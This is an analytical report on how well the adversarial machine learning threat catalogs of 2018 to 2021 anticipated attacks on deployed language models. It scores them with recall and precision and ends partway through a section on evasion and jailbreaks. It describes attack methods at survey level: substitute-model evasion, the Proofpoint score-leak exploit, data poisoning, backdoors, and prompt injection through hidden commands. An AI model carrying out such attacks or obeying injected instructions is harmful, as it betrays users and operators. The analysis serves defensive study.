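# How Well Early Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Catalogs Predicted Real Attacks on Deployed Language Models

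## The threat catalogs of 2018 to 2021 and the systems they had in mind

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack computer systems that learn from data and how to defend them. Historians of the field usually date its start to 2004, with papers on fooling spam filters. By the late 2010s researchers were publishing hundreds of papers on the subject, and companies, standards bodies and academics began sorting the attacks into threat catalogs, which are published lists or taxonomies of attacks.

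The main catalogs date from about 2018 to 2021, shortly before large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reached the general public. Hundreds of millions of people came to use LLMs, and attackers began targeting the models. Most of the attacks came after the catalogs were published, so comparing the catalogs' entries with the record up to December 2026 is an unplanned test of the authors' foresight. How fair the test is depends on what the authors were trying to do and what kind of machine they had in mind.

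### Models, classifiers and prompts

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write it as h_θ(x), where x is the input and θ the parameters. During training, an algorithm searches for parameter values that make the outputs fit a set of examples. In the next phase, called inference, the operator runs the trained model on new inputs, usually with the parameters fixed.

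A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. *SoK* gives the example of a classifier that labels a program file as malicious or benign, typically by assigning a probability to each label.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it reply to text with text. The text it receives, called the prompt, can hold a user's question, the developer's instructions and a document to work on, all in one stream. An LLM is deployed when people outside its developer's test team use it in a product or service.

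The catalogs also classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, such as its parameters or training method. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

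Five attack names recur under varying labels:

- Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives the output the attacker wants.
- Data poisoning means planting data that a model will learn from, so as to change its behavior.
- A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it.
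- Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data.

### Two academic surveys

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") first circulated in November 2016 and appeared at an IEEE security symposium in 2018. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) cites the symposium version. *SoK* was meant to provide a common vocabulary for work scattered across security, statistics and machine learning. It sorts attacks by the security property they target (confidentiality, integrity or availability) and by the stage of the pipeline where the attacker intervenes. Attacks on training mostly alter or inject training examples. Attacks at inference either make the model produce a chosen output or extract information from it.

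They also explain why such attacks should exist at all. Learning theory offers a guarantee of the form

P(|r(h*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where r is a function's expected error, h* is the best function in the family under consideration and ĥ is the one that training found. In words, training very probably lands close to the best available function. The guarantee assumes that the inputs in use come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and most attacks work by breaking that assumption, at training time or at inference. It is also only a guarantee about averages. A model can score almost perfectly on its test set while being wrong about inputs that hardly ever occur in nature, and an attacker is free to send exactly those.

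This argument applies to more than classifiers, but the survey is mostly about them. Papernot and colleagues say they focus on classification for brevity, and that most work up to then had used supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its correct answer.

Biggio and Roli wrote *Wild Patterns* (2017) partly to correct the field's history. Many papers dated the field to 2014, when researchers found that imperceptible changes to a picture could fool a deep neural network. *Wild Patterns* traces it back a decade further, to work showing that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email would get it past a linear filter and leave it readable. It describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and splits knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the parameters. Biggio and Roli doubt that a pure black-box attack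 exists, because even an attacker with no inside information knows what the system is for, and so has some idea of the kind of data it was trained on and which changes to an input could matter.

The survey also gives the clearest case for using a threat list to anticipate attacks. It recommends that designers identify threats and simulate them before deployment, whereas defenders usually respond to attacks they have already suffered. But Biggio and Roli's framework covers only attacks on supervised learning.

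### NIST and Microsoft, late 2019

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) as a draft report, NISTIR 8269, on October 30, 2019. The report reviewed more than a dozen earlier surveys, including Biggio's and Papernot's, and merged their terms into one hierarchy of attacks, defenses and consequences.

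The hierarchy lists data access and poisoning under training. It lists evasion under inference, along with what the draft calls oracle attacks, which include extraction, membership inference and inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers). The draft explains well how these attacks combine. An attacker queries a model through its API, collects pairs of inputs and outputs, and uses them to train a substitute model. The attacker then develops deceptive inputs against the substitute, whose internals are fully visible. Because inputs that fool one model often fool another, the attacker can then send them to the real target.

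Tabassi and colleagues stated that they did not intend the taxonomy to be exhaustive and did not try to quantify how likely any attack was or how much harm it would do. They noted that most research had dealt with supervised learning, typically image classification. The report remained a draft, and NIST withdrew it on March 8, 2023 in favor of a new document.

Days after the draft came out, Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published a list for a wider audience of engineers, lawyers and policymakers. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) reported that more than 200 papers on adversarial failures had appeared in two years, too many for practitioners to follow. They tried out an early version on Microsoft's own teams and 23 outside partners. Of the seventeen failure modes in the published list, eleven are intentional, caused by an adversary,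 and six are unintentional, such as when a system fails under conditions its developers never tested.

| No. | Intentional failure mode | What the attacker does | An example the authors give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perturbation attack | Modifies a query to get a desired response | Noise on an X-ray image turns a "normal" reading into "abnormal" |
| 2 | Poisoning attack | Contaminates the training phase | Malicious samples, at a rate of 8%, changed a model's dosage of the drug warfarin by 75.06% for half of patients |
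| 3 | Model inversion | Recovers private features through careful queries | Researchers rebuilt recognizable faces from a name and access to the model |
| 4 | Membership inference | Determines whether a record was in the training data | A medical model dealing with patients' main procedures |
| 5 | Model stealing | Recreates the model through legitimate queries | Researchers recovered a credit-risk model in 1,150 queries and under ten minutes |
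| 6 | Reprogramming | Makes the system do a task its creator never intended | An image classifier ended up counting squares |
| 7 | Adversarial example in the physical domain | Puts a misleading input into the physical world | Specially patterned glasses defeat face recognition |
| 8 | Malicious provider recovering training data | Sells or hosts a model, then extracts the customer's data from it | Researchers reconstructed faces and texts from the model alone |
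| 9 | Attacking the supply chain | Tampers with a model that others will download | A public library held 22 image models with no checksum to reveal tampering |
| 10 | Backdoor | Trains a model for someone else and hides a trigger in it | A sign reader takes a stop sign for a speed limit when it bears a certain sticker |
| 11 | Exploiting software dependencies | Uses an ordinary software bug and leaves the algorithm alone | Corrupt input triggers a flaw in a library under an image recognizer |

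Siva Kumar and colleagues also recorded whether the attack in each mode breaks the traditional rules of access. Only modes 8 to 11 do. In the first seven, the attacker uses the system as any customer might, without having to get past a password or permission check. They stress the difference largely because software developers and lawyers who saw the list kept translating its entries into familiar offenses such as data theft. Microsoft built the taxonomy into its software development process, along with a scale for rating the new flaws. Siva Kumar and colleagues called the list a living document that would change as the threats did.

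### Seventy-eight risks from Berryville

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) approached the problem from software engineering. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (January 2020) divided a generic system into nine components, from raw data in the world through training to outputs, and identified 78 risks in the individual components and the system as a whole. They say they did the work mostly to organize their own thinking.

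"An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems" lists 78 risks, many of them engineering faults that involve no attacker. Its top ten includes adversarial examples, data poisoning and manipulation of systems that keep learning in use, but also overfitting and irreproducible results. It sorts deliberate attacks into six types, according to whether the attacker manipulates or extracts the training data, the input or the model. The paper ranks adversarial examples first, but complains that they overshadow every other risk in most people's minds and argues that data deserves more concern.

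An entry called "API encoding" appears far down the document, among the system-wide risks. It warns that data may end up encoded in a command, or a command in data, and adds that "when data and API information are mixed, bad things happen in security." The entry is only a few lines long, its other questions concern time, state and authentication, and it did not make the top ten. Its warning is relevant to the later problem of prompt injection, in which an LLM application follows instructions in text that it should have treated as data.

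McGraw and colleagues also claimed, more boldly than most catalog authors, that risks to their generic system would almost certainly apply to any specific one. BIML applied this idea in January 2024, when it published a version of the analysis adapted to LLMs.

### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and its eleven cases

On October 22, 2020, Microsoft announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, made with MITRE, a US research nonprofit, and eleven other organizations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. In an earlier Microsoft survey of 28 organizations, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The matrix was intended for security analysts, who watch corporate networks for intruders. They already used MITRE's ATT&CK, a table of hackers' known techniques arranged by purpose, so the new matrix used the same layout. Some of its techniques were specific to machine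 learning, and others came from ATT&CK, since real attackers mix the two.

The introduction to the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) lists nine kinds of attack, most of which also appear among Microsoft's eleven modes. The overlap is unsurprising, since Siva Kumar was a lead contact for the project. Its contributors also included Papernot and all four people who wrote the Berryville analysis, and MITRE had helped write the NIST draft. Because these catalogs share contributors and draw on the same papers, an attack's appearance in several of them is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems.

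Microsoft and MITRE set the matrix apart by seeding it with techniques they had vetted as effective against systems in production. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed machine learning research at MITRE, defended the choice in an interview that MITRE published, saying that people who try to imagine every possible vulnerability "never get anywhere". By the maintainers' own account, the matrix was an inventory rather than a prediction. They wrote that "Only known bad is listed in the Matrix" and acknowledged that it was a first attempt that collated techniques but offered no way to rank the risks.

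The evidence behind it was the eleven case studies on the *Case Studies Page*, and who carried them out matters as much as what they did.

| Case | System attacked | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI misconfiguration | A face-recognition company's private code repository | An outside security researcher |
| GPT-2 replication | OpenAI's language model | Machine learning researchers |
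| Proofpoint evasion | An email protection filter | Two machine learning researchers |
| Tay poisoning | Microsoft's Twitter chatbot | Ordinary Twitter users acting together |
| Azure service | An internal Microsoft service | Microsoft's own red team |
| Microsoft Edge AI | An image model in a new product | Microsoft's own red team |
| Physical attack on face identification | A commercial face-identification service | MITRE's red team |
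| Machine translation | Google, Bing and Systran translation services | A research group at UC Berkeley |
| VirusTotal poisoning | Malware classifiers fed by a file-sharing platform | An unidentified uploader |
| Cylance bypass | A malware detector | Researchers at the security firm Skylight |
| Camera hijack | A face-recognition check for opening accounts | Impostors using victims' identities |

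Researchers or red teams (groups that attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weak points) carried out eight of the eleven cases. The other three were Tay, VirusTotal and the camera hijack. The Clearview case is among the eight because its case study credits a named security researcher, although Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* describes the intruder as "an attacker". Nobody has named the person who uploaded the VirusTotal samples, so counting that case as malicious is an inference from the uploader's conduct. A draft dated September 29, 2020 had a shorter list, which included Tay but not VirusTotal or the camera hijack.

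The three outside cases also used simple techniques. Tay learned from its conversations, so users fed it abuse until it repeated the abuse, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. The VirusTotal uploader ran a piece of ransomware through a tool that rewrites code and submitted the variants in bulk. Several security vendors then classified the files as that ransomware, although most of the files would not run. The camera hijackers bought cheap phones and stolen identity details, animated still photographs to make the faces blink, and fed the video to the verification app in place of the live camera. None of the three needed the optimization methods that fill the academic surveys. The Clearview researcher used no adversarial machine learning technique, only an account that a misconfigured server let anyone register.

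### ENISA's two reports, and ATLAS

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) published a broad catalog, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*, in December 2020. It lists 74 threats in eight categories, and some threats appear in more than one. The categories include disasters, power and service outages, and legal action as well as deliberate abuse. ENISA compiled the list by identifying the assets at each stage of an AI system's life cycle and asking how each could fail.

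ENISA's catalog is unusual among the catalogs in discussing who would attack. Its list includes criminals, insiders, states, terrorists, activists, business competitors, and unskilled users of other people's tools. In one example, criminals hack AI chatbots to steal credit card data. ENISA noted that the order of the list did not reflect likelihood.

A year later, ENISA narrowed its scope in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), which examined 40 common algorithms and listed six threats with seven sub-threats. The six are evasion, oracle attacks, poisoning, disclosure of the model or its data, compromise of the application's components, and failure or malfunction. Failure includes the "sponge example", an input built to make a model compute for as long as possible and so deny service to others. The report leaves out threats to supporting infrastructure. It notes that classification,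 the most common form of learning, also has the most known examples of vulnerabilities.

In 2021 MITRE turned the Threat Matrix into ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, a knowledge base in the same ATT&CK style. Its entries are the hardest to date of any catalog's because the matrix's maintainers had promised routine updates from the start. An attack listed in ATLAS today may not have been listed in 2021.

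### A classifier behind an interface

The examples in these catalogs show what kind of system their authors had in mind. Eight of Microsoft's eleven intentional modes use examples from image or face recognition, and the other three use drug dosage, patient records and credit risk. *SoK* uses a malware classifier, a network intrusion detector and a self-driving car that reads road signs. *Wild Patterns* uses spam, malware and pictures of objects. The introduction to the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* describes a model behind an API that can be used only by sending a query and observing the response.

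The catalogs' definitions also reflect the systems they had in mind. The glossary in the NIST draft defines an adversarial example as a clean input plus a small, deliberately chosen perturbation that makes the model output an incorrect answer. ENISA similarly describes evasion as a search for small perturbations that cause large changes in the output. Both definitions fit attacks on stop sign recognition or virus scanners well, but they assume there is an original input to perturb. The NIST definition also requires a correct answer, which a request to write an essay does not have.

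The catalogs did cover language systems. McGraw and colleagues used Google's translation model to show how their nine components map onto a real product, and noted that an attacker might tamper with a generative model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is. Three of the matrix's eleven cases involve language: Tay, the translation services and GPT-2. Only GPT-2 was an LLM in the present sense. Researchers replicated it without using any prompts. They gathered similar training data with the help of OpenAI's public documentation, adapted another openly available model and trained their own copy.

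## How to score a catalog as a forecast, and the record to score it against

We can grade a weather forecaster by taking many days given a 70% chance of rain and checking whether it rained on about 70% of them. The threat catalogs gave no such probabilities, and several said so. Read literally, an entry claims only that an attack is possible, so no number of years without that attack can refute it.

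A catalog does predict something in a weaker sense, because it leaves things out. A security team with a few weeks uses it to decide where to look. Microsoft's list of seventeen failure modes directs the team toward those seventeen and, in effect, away from everything else. Biggio and Roli had this use in mind when they urged designers to simulate threats before deployment. So it is fair to ask whether a catalog would have led a team to prepare for the attacks that came. Most authors did not promise a forecast, so a poor score would not mean they had broken a promise.

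### Recall, precision and lead time

People who build search engines have a similar problem. A page of search results carries no probabilities, yet some pages are clearly better than others. Two of their measures work for catalogs as well. Let L be the set of attack classes in a catalog and O the set of attack classes that attackers have actually used. Then

recall = |L ∩ O| / |O|

precision = |L ∩ O| / |L|

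where the bars mean "the number of classes in" and L ∩ O is the set of classes that appear in both. Recall is the share of observed attacks that the catalog listed. Precision is the share of listed attacks that attackers have since used. Suppose a catalog lists ten classes and attackers go on to use eight, six of them from the list. Recall is 6/8, or 75%, and precision is 6/10, or 60%.

An entry for an attack that never happens wastes some reading and perhaps some testing, while a missing entry can leave a system open to attack. This difference favors long lists and partly excuses the length of ENISA's list of 74 threats and the Berryville group's list of 78 risks. But a catalog of everything imaginable would have perfect recall and help nobody, so precision must count too. Overall accuracy can't be calculated, because that would require counting the attacks that nobody listed and nobody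 carried out.

For a fixed list, precision can rise over time but not fall, because a class that attackers have used once stays used. Any precision figure for December 2026 is therefore a minimum. Recall can go up or down as new attacks appear.

Lead time is the date of the first known attack minus the date of the catalog. An entry can count as a forecast only if its lead time is positive. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in March 2016, and the Threat Matrix included the case in October 2020, so the lead time is about minus four and a half years. The entry may still have been useful to defenders, but it doesn't count as a prediction of that attack.

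### How broad entries inflate the score

The first item on Microsoft's 2019 list is the perturbation attack, in which the attacker modifies a query to get a desired response. Rewording a request until a chatbot writes a phishing email it was supposed to refuse to write fits this definition. On a generous reading, the definition also covers hiding commands in a web page that a chatbot will summarize, and sending a company's chatbot extremely long tasks to run up the company's bill. A scorer who relies only on the wording would therefore credit this one item with predicting three different attacks.

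Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrated that line with noise added to an X-ray. An engineer who acted on it in 2019 would have tested a model against small changes to its inputs and learned nothing about commands in web pages. In the extreme case, a catalog whose only entry is "attackers will misuse the system" would score 100% on both recall and precision.

The remedy is to judge the mechanism that an entry describes, and to allow for partial credit. That gives four verdicts:

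- **Named in advance**: a catalog entry described the mechanism closely enough to send a defender to the right place.
- **Covered loosely**: the attack fits only under a broader entry that did not describe its mechanism.
- **Absent**: no entry covers the attack.
- **Not yet realized**: a catalog listed the attack, but no malicious incident of it against a deployed LLM is known.

The verdicts "named in advance", "covered loosely" and "absent" apply to attacks that have happened. Strict recall counts only the attacks named in advance, while generous recall also counts those covered loosely. "Not yet realized" applies to catalog entries whose attacks have not yet happened, and these entries lower precision. Careful readers will sometimes disagree about whether an attack was named or only covered loosely. A workable test is to ask what a competent engineer in 2021 would have checked after reading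 the entry and its example, without knowing what came later.

### Which attacks count

A malicious incident is an attack by someone who meant to gain or do harm. A demonstration is an attack by researchers or a red team, even if the target was a live product. The distinction greatly affects the score, because only three of the eleven case studies behind the Threat Matrix describe attacks by outsiders who were not doing research or testing.

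A decent argument for counting demonstrations is that they are often enough to decide what to fix. The researchers who got malware past Cylance's detector showed that the product was vulnerable, and a defender would have been foolish to wait for a criminal to do the same.

Research demonstrations shouldn't count as hits when the forecast is about attackers. Researchers pick a method because it is new or instructive, have months to make it work, and don't need to make money from it, whereas criminals pick whatever is cheapest, as the camera hijackers in the Threat Matrix did. If demonstrations counted, the catalogs would score well almost automatically, because most of their entries came from published research and researchers went on publishing.

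Counting only malicious incidents also introduces bias, because researchers publish their successful attacks while criminals hide theirs, and victims often don't report attacks or even notice them. An attack with fifty papers and no known victim may have no victims, or it may have victims who never found out. Intent can also be hard to establish, as with the unidentified VirusTotal uploader. "Not yet realized" therefore means only that no malicious incident is known, and the label is least reliable for attacks that leave no trace, such as copying private data out of a model.

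### Fifty-nine entries in MITRE's data file

MITRE's ATLAS, the successor to the Threat Matrix, makes a rough calculation of precision possible because its maintainers began rating each technique by the evidence behind it in September 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated if it has worked in a red team exercise or on a realistic AI-enabled system, and Realized if a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident. The distinction between Demonstrated and Realized is close to the one between demonstrations and malicious incidents. MITRE built the ratings for defenders with limited time, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes them as a way to tell emerging threats from mature ones.

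The July 2026 data file from MITRE ATLAS (2026) also gives a creation date for every technique. Fifty-nine entries have the earliest date, May 13, 2021. MITRE tags each entry with the kinds of systems it applies to: "predictive AI" such as classifiers, "generative AI" such as LLMs, "agentic AI" that can act through tools, and "enterprise" for ordinary company computing.

| Tag on the entries dated May 13, 2021 | Entries | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible |
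|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise only | 13 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Predictive AI only | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Includes generative AI | 38 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| All | 59 | 27 | 23 | 9 |

On the simplest reading, precision is 27/59, or 46%. It rises to 50/59, or 85%, if demonstrations also count, so the result depends heavily on how an attack is defined.

Even the lower figure is hard to accept as a measure of prediction, because many of the 59 entries are steps that almost any attacker takes, such as searching the victim's website, buying consumer hardware such as phones, or accessing a model through its API. MITRE rates the hardware and API entries Realized, but both steps were obvious without a forecast. Scoring only the five attack names that recur across the catalogs gives a different figure. ATLAS has Realized entries for three of them (evasion, data poisoning and model extraction), or 60%, while it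 rates inserting a backdoor trigger Demonstrated and membership inference Feasible. With only five names, one changed rating would move the figure by 20 points.

Broad entries also inflate this count, because one success anywhere beneath an entry is enough to rate it Realized. ATLAS divides some techniques into narrower sub-techniques. Among the 59 entries, 17 of the 31 top-level techniques are Realized (55%), compared with 10 of the 28 sub-techniques (36%). For example, MITRE dates "Manipulate AI Model" to 2021 and rates it Realized, but its two sub-techniques from 2021, which cover changing a model's weights and changing its architecture, are only Demonstrated. Its only Realized sub-technique covers hiding ordinary malware in a model file. MITRE added that sub-technique in April 2025, and the 2021 entry seems to be rated Realized because of it.

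#### Dates, wording and missing LLMs

The dates themselves are unreliable. In its June 2021 launch note, MITRE ATLAS (2021) counted 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques, 47 in all, so at least 12 of the 59 entries cannot have been separate items on the launch list, whatever their date field contains. If all 47 launch entries are still in the file, precision for the launch list is between 15/47 (32%, if all 12 extra entries are Realized) and 27/47 (57%, if none of them are).

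MITRE has also kept rewriting the entries. All 59 have a last-modified date in May or July 2026. Some changes may have only added a tag, but others are substantial. An entry on attacks through AI software, dated May 2021, now cites a December 2022 compromise of the machine learning library PyTorch and warns about package names that LLMs invent. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalog of defenses, preserves an earlier version of the entry on poisoned training data. That version, *Poison Training Data*, describes an attacker who modifies a dataset or its labels. The July 2026 version adds fine-tuning data (the smaller set used to adapt a finished model) and the feedback a system collects from its users. Both additions suit LLMs well, but they should not count toward a score for 2021.

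Revising an old catalog can lower its score as well as raise it. MITRE D3FEND preserves an ATLAS technique, *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, whose number falls between those of two entries from May 2021, which suggests that it is about as old. The ATLAS file no longer contains that number, but it has very similar text under a new number, dated July 31, 2026. Anyone scoring the catalog by that date would conclude that MITRE thought of the attack five years later than it probably did.

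The most serious limit for this report is that an entry can be rated Realized without any attack on an LLM. MITRE also applies all 38 entries tagged for generative AI to predictive AI, so an attack on a malware scanner could have earned the rating. The incident may also predate the listing, since Tay and the other early cases qualify. Half of the 38 entries are rated Realized, but the share with a malicious incident against a deployed LLM after 2021 could be much smaller.

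The same file gives a crude version of recall. Of its 178 techniques and sub-techniques, 68 are Realized, and 27 of those (40%) date from May 2021. The denominator is again a mixture. It includes prompt injection, which MITRE added in October 2023, but also phishing, deepfakes and other uses of AI against people, which the early catalogs mostly did not set out to cover. Both percentages depend more on how MITRE divides up its entries than on anyone's foresight in 2021. It is safer to take the original wording from the catalogs of 2018 to 2021 and use the later file only to find incidents, which then need checking one at a time.

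### OWASP's 7,714 incidents

ATLAS records whether an attack has happened, and a single incident is enough. The most ambitious recent attempt to measure how often attacks happen is the new edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications (OWASP, 2026), published on August 3, 2026. It comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its ranked lists of software risks. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgment. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's announcement (OWASP, 2026) that the project tested that expertise against thousands of incidents for this edition.

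Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project had gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Automated classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them (86%) to sort them by type of risk. OWASP then combined the practitioners' vote with the incident data, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight. The project's leaders favored the vote because they did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgment of hundreds of people.

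The most useful disagreements between the practitioner vote and the incident record were over prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, as they had in earlier editions, but a ranking by incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners placed misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents and finished seventh overall.

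The final order depends on more than the announced weights. If OWASP had applied them to plain rankings, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where a lower score is better. Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti reports full agreement between vote and data, would have scored 2 if it came second in both, and would have taken first place. It finished second, so OWASP must have weighted something more detailed than rankings or used judgment at the end. Invicti says prompt injection kept the top spot mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low count, so that explanation is worth testing.

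#### Do good defenses explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the low number of publicly recorded prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". In its report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP writes, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the public count understates a risk that mature teams spend a lot to hold off.

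Defenses can keep attacks rare even when the risk is serious, just as good fire codes reduce the number of fires without making fire less dangerous. But explaining a low attack count this way requires independent evidence that defenses reduced it. Without that evidence, any count could be used to support a high ranking, since a high count would be read as a sign of serious risk and a low one as a sign that people take the risk seriously.

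Crediting the low count to successful resistance also fits badly with other parts of the same discussion. OWASP's central advice is to assume that attackers will fool the model and to limit the damage when they do. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. OWASP could reply that the surrounding system prevents the harm, because a model that obeys an injected command lacks permission to do anything harmful. That would reconcile the two claims, but only if companies have built such systems. Plenty of companies have put LLMs into products without a mature security team, and their failures should be turning up in the record.

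A simpler explanation is that public vulnerability databases are designed for patchable bugs, so they would hold few prompt injection entries even if attacks were common. An entry usually describes a flaw in a particular product, with the affected versions and often a fix. Researchers report many of these flaws before anyone exploits them. Prompt injection fits that format poorly. The weakness lies in how LLMs read text, so a vendor may have no single faulty line of code to correct. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can also change it quickly without publishing anything.

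The way records were sorted may also have lowered the count for prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine describes prompt injection as a route to other harms, including disclosure of sensitive information, and victims notice the harm rather than the method. If a command hidden in an email makes an assistant forward private files, a classifier might reasonably file the case under sensitive information disclosure, or under excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model too much power to act. To the extent that each record received only one label, records labeled by consequence would not have counted as prompt injection. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency finished second and third, which may be relevant.

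Misinformation is a useful check on this reasoning because it needs no attacker. When a chatbot invents a legal precedent and a lawyer cites it in court, reporters can see the error, and a database of AI harms will record it. A company that finds a hidden command in its mail system has strong reasons not to disclose it. This difference in visibility would make misinformation look more common in the database, and prompt injection less common, regardless of anyone's defenses.

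Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, gave ReversingLabs the more general explanation that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm. He seems right about the vote, but the incident data include vulnerability entries, which can describe flaws that never hurt anybody. The 7,714 records are therefore not a count of attacks, and many would not qualify as malicious incidents.

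Criminals may also have made little use of prompt injection because older methods still pay better. OWASP's figures cannot separate this explanation from the others. Companies' own logs would be better evidence. If defenses explain the low count, those logs should show many blocked attempts, and comparable products with weak defenses should be compromised often. If criminals simply prefer other methods, attempts should be rare everywhere.

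When scoring the catalogs, it is best not to treat a count of database entries as a count of attacks. MITRE ATLAS can rate prompt injection Realized even though it ranks low in OWASP's data, because the ATLAS rating shows only whether an attack has ever happened, while the OWASP ranking depends on how often someone recorded it.

### Gartner's 30%

One forecast from the period included a number and a date. In October 2019 the research firm Gartner predicted that, through 2022, 30% of all AI cyberattacks would use poisoning of training data, theft of AI models or adversarial samples to attack AI-powered systems. These techniques correspond to poisoning, model extraction and evasion, so Gartner was in effect predicting that attackers would use the core techniques in the academic catalogs.

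The forecast that 30% of "AI cyberattacks" would use poisoning, theft or evasion is hard to check because the denominator is unclear. The term might mean attacks on AI systems, attacks carried out with the help of AI, or both. If it means attacks on AI systems, 30% is a modest claim, because poisoning, theft and evasion made up most of what people then meant by attacking such a system. If it includes attacks that only use AI, such as phishing emails written by a language model, the claim is much bolder. A year later, the introduction to the Threat Matrix repeated the figure as 30% of cyberattacks, without the "AI". That version was surely false, because ordinary phishing, stolen passwords and ransomware would have far outnumbered attacks on machine learning models in any year up to 2022.

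Nobody counted all AI cyberattacks under any of these definitions. The closest substitute is the Threat Matrix's set of eleven cases, which easily meets Gartner's forecast. Six cases involve adversarial samples and two involve poisoning, which makes 73%. The replication of GPT-2 might count as model theft and the camera hijack as an adversarial sample, which would raise the share to 91%. But the maintainers were collecting attacks on machine learning, so they were bound to find these techniques. Most of the eleven were demonstrations, only three were malicious incidents, and some happened before Gartner made its prediction.

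Other parts of the wording would be ambiguous even with perfect data. Gartner did not specify whether failed attempts count, or whether "through 2022" refers to the period as a whole or to each year in it. A testable version would have named a database, defined which of its records were attacks on AI systems, and set a date for the count. As written, the forecast should be scored as neither a hit nor a miss.

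Gartner's prediction would have limited value in any case, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about a month before the prediction's window closed. Even a clear result would have described attacks on the spam filters, malware scanners and face-recognition systems of the preceding three years, and hardly any on LLM chatbots.

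## Evasion: from adversarial examples to jailbreaks

Evasion is the leading entry in several of the catalogs. Microsoft's list opens with it, the Berryville group ranked it as the top risk, and it accounts for six of the eleven cases behind the Threat Matrix. It also looks closely related to jailbreaking, which ChatGPT's users were trying within weeks of the release. A jailbreak is an input that gets an LLM to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In both attacks, the attacker changes only the model's input, not the model itself. The catalogs deserve credit for foreseeing jailbreaks only if the two attacks have more in common than that.

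### The smallest change that works

Researchers call the altered input in an evasion attack an adversarial example. The attacker usually starts from a natural input x, such as a photograph, and looks for a small change δ that makes a classifier f give a different answer:

minimize ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The bars stand for the size of the change, which can be measured in several ways. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) gives two examples. A sticker that makes a self-driving car detect a stop sign that isn't there alters few pixels, though possibly by a lot, so the change is small when measured by the number of altered pixels. Photos of a damaged car, subtly doctored to inflate an insurance claim, may differ from the originals everywhere, but no pixel changes much.

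A second version of the problem fixes a limit ε in advance and looks for the most damaging change within it:

maximize L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct answer and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y.

An attacker with white-box access can solve this with gradients. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if the pixel were made slightly brighter. The attacker nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, trims the change back to the limit and repeats. Training a neural network uses the same calculation, but the developer holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the parameters.

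An attacker without the parameters can query the model with many variants of an input and keep whichever ones help. The attacker can also train a substitute model, as the NIST draft described, and compute gradients on that, or edit the input by hand and check how the model responds.

### Proofpoint's leaked scores

In 2019 the researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers used a substitute model to get past Proofpoint's email protection system, which wrote its machine learning scores into email headers. According to the *Case Studies Page*, Pearce and Landers collected these scores and trained the substitute on them. They then used an algorithm to search the substitute for weaknesses, and used what they learned to write malicious emails that the real system scored favorably. The flaw is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634.

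The leaked scores made this much easier. If a filter only delivers or blocks a message, each test email reveals one bit, and most small edits seem to have no effect. With a score, the attacker can see that an edit helped slightly even if the email would still be blocked. Working on a copy also hides the search, because Proofpoint's staff cannot see queries to a model on the attacker's own computer.

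The textbook formula requires an adversarial example to look almost identical to the original input, but a phishing email only has to still fool its recipient. Jailbreaks have the same kind of constraint, since the rewritten request still has to get the attacker a useful answer.

### Making an image classifier count squares

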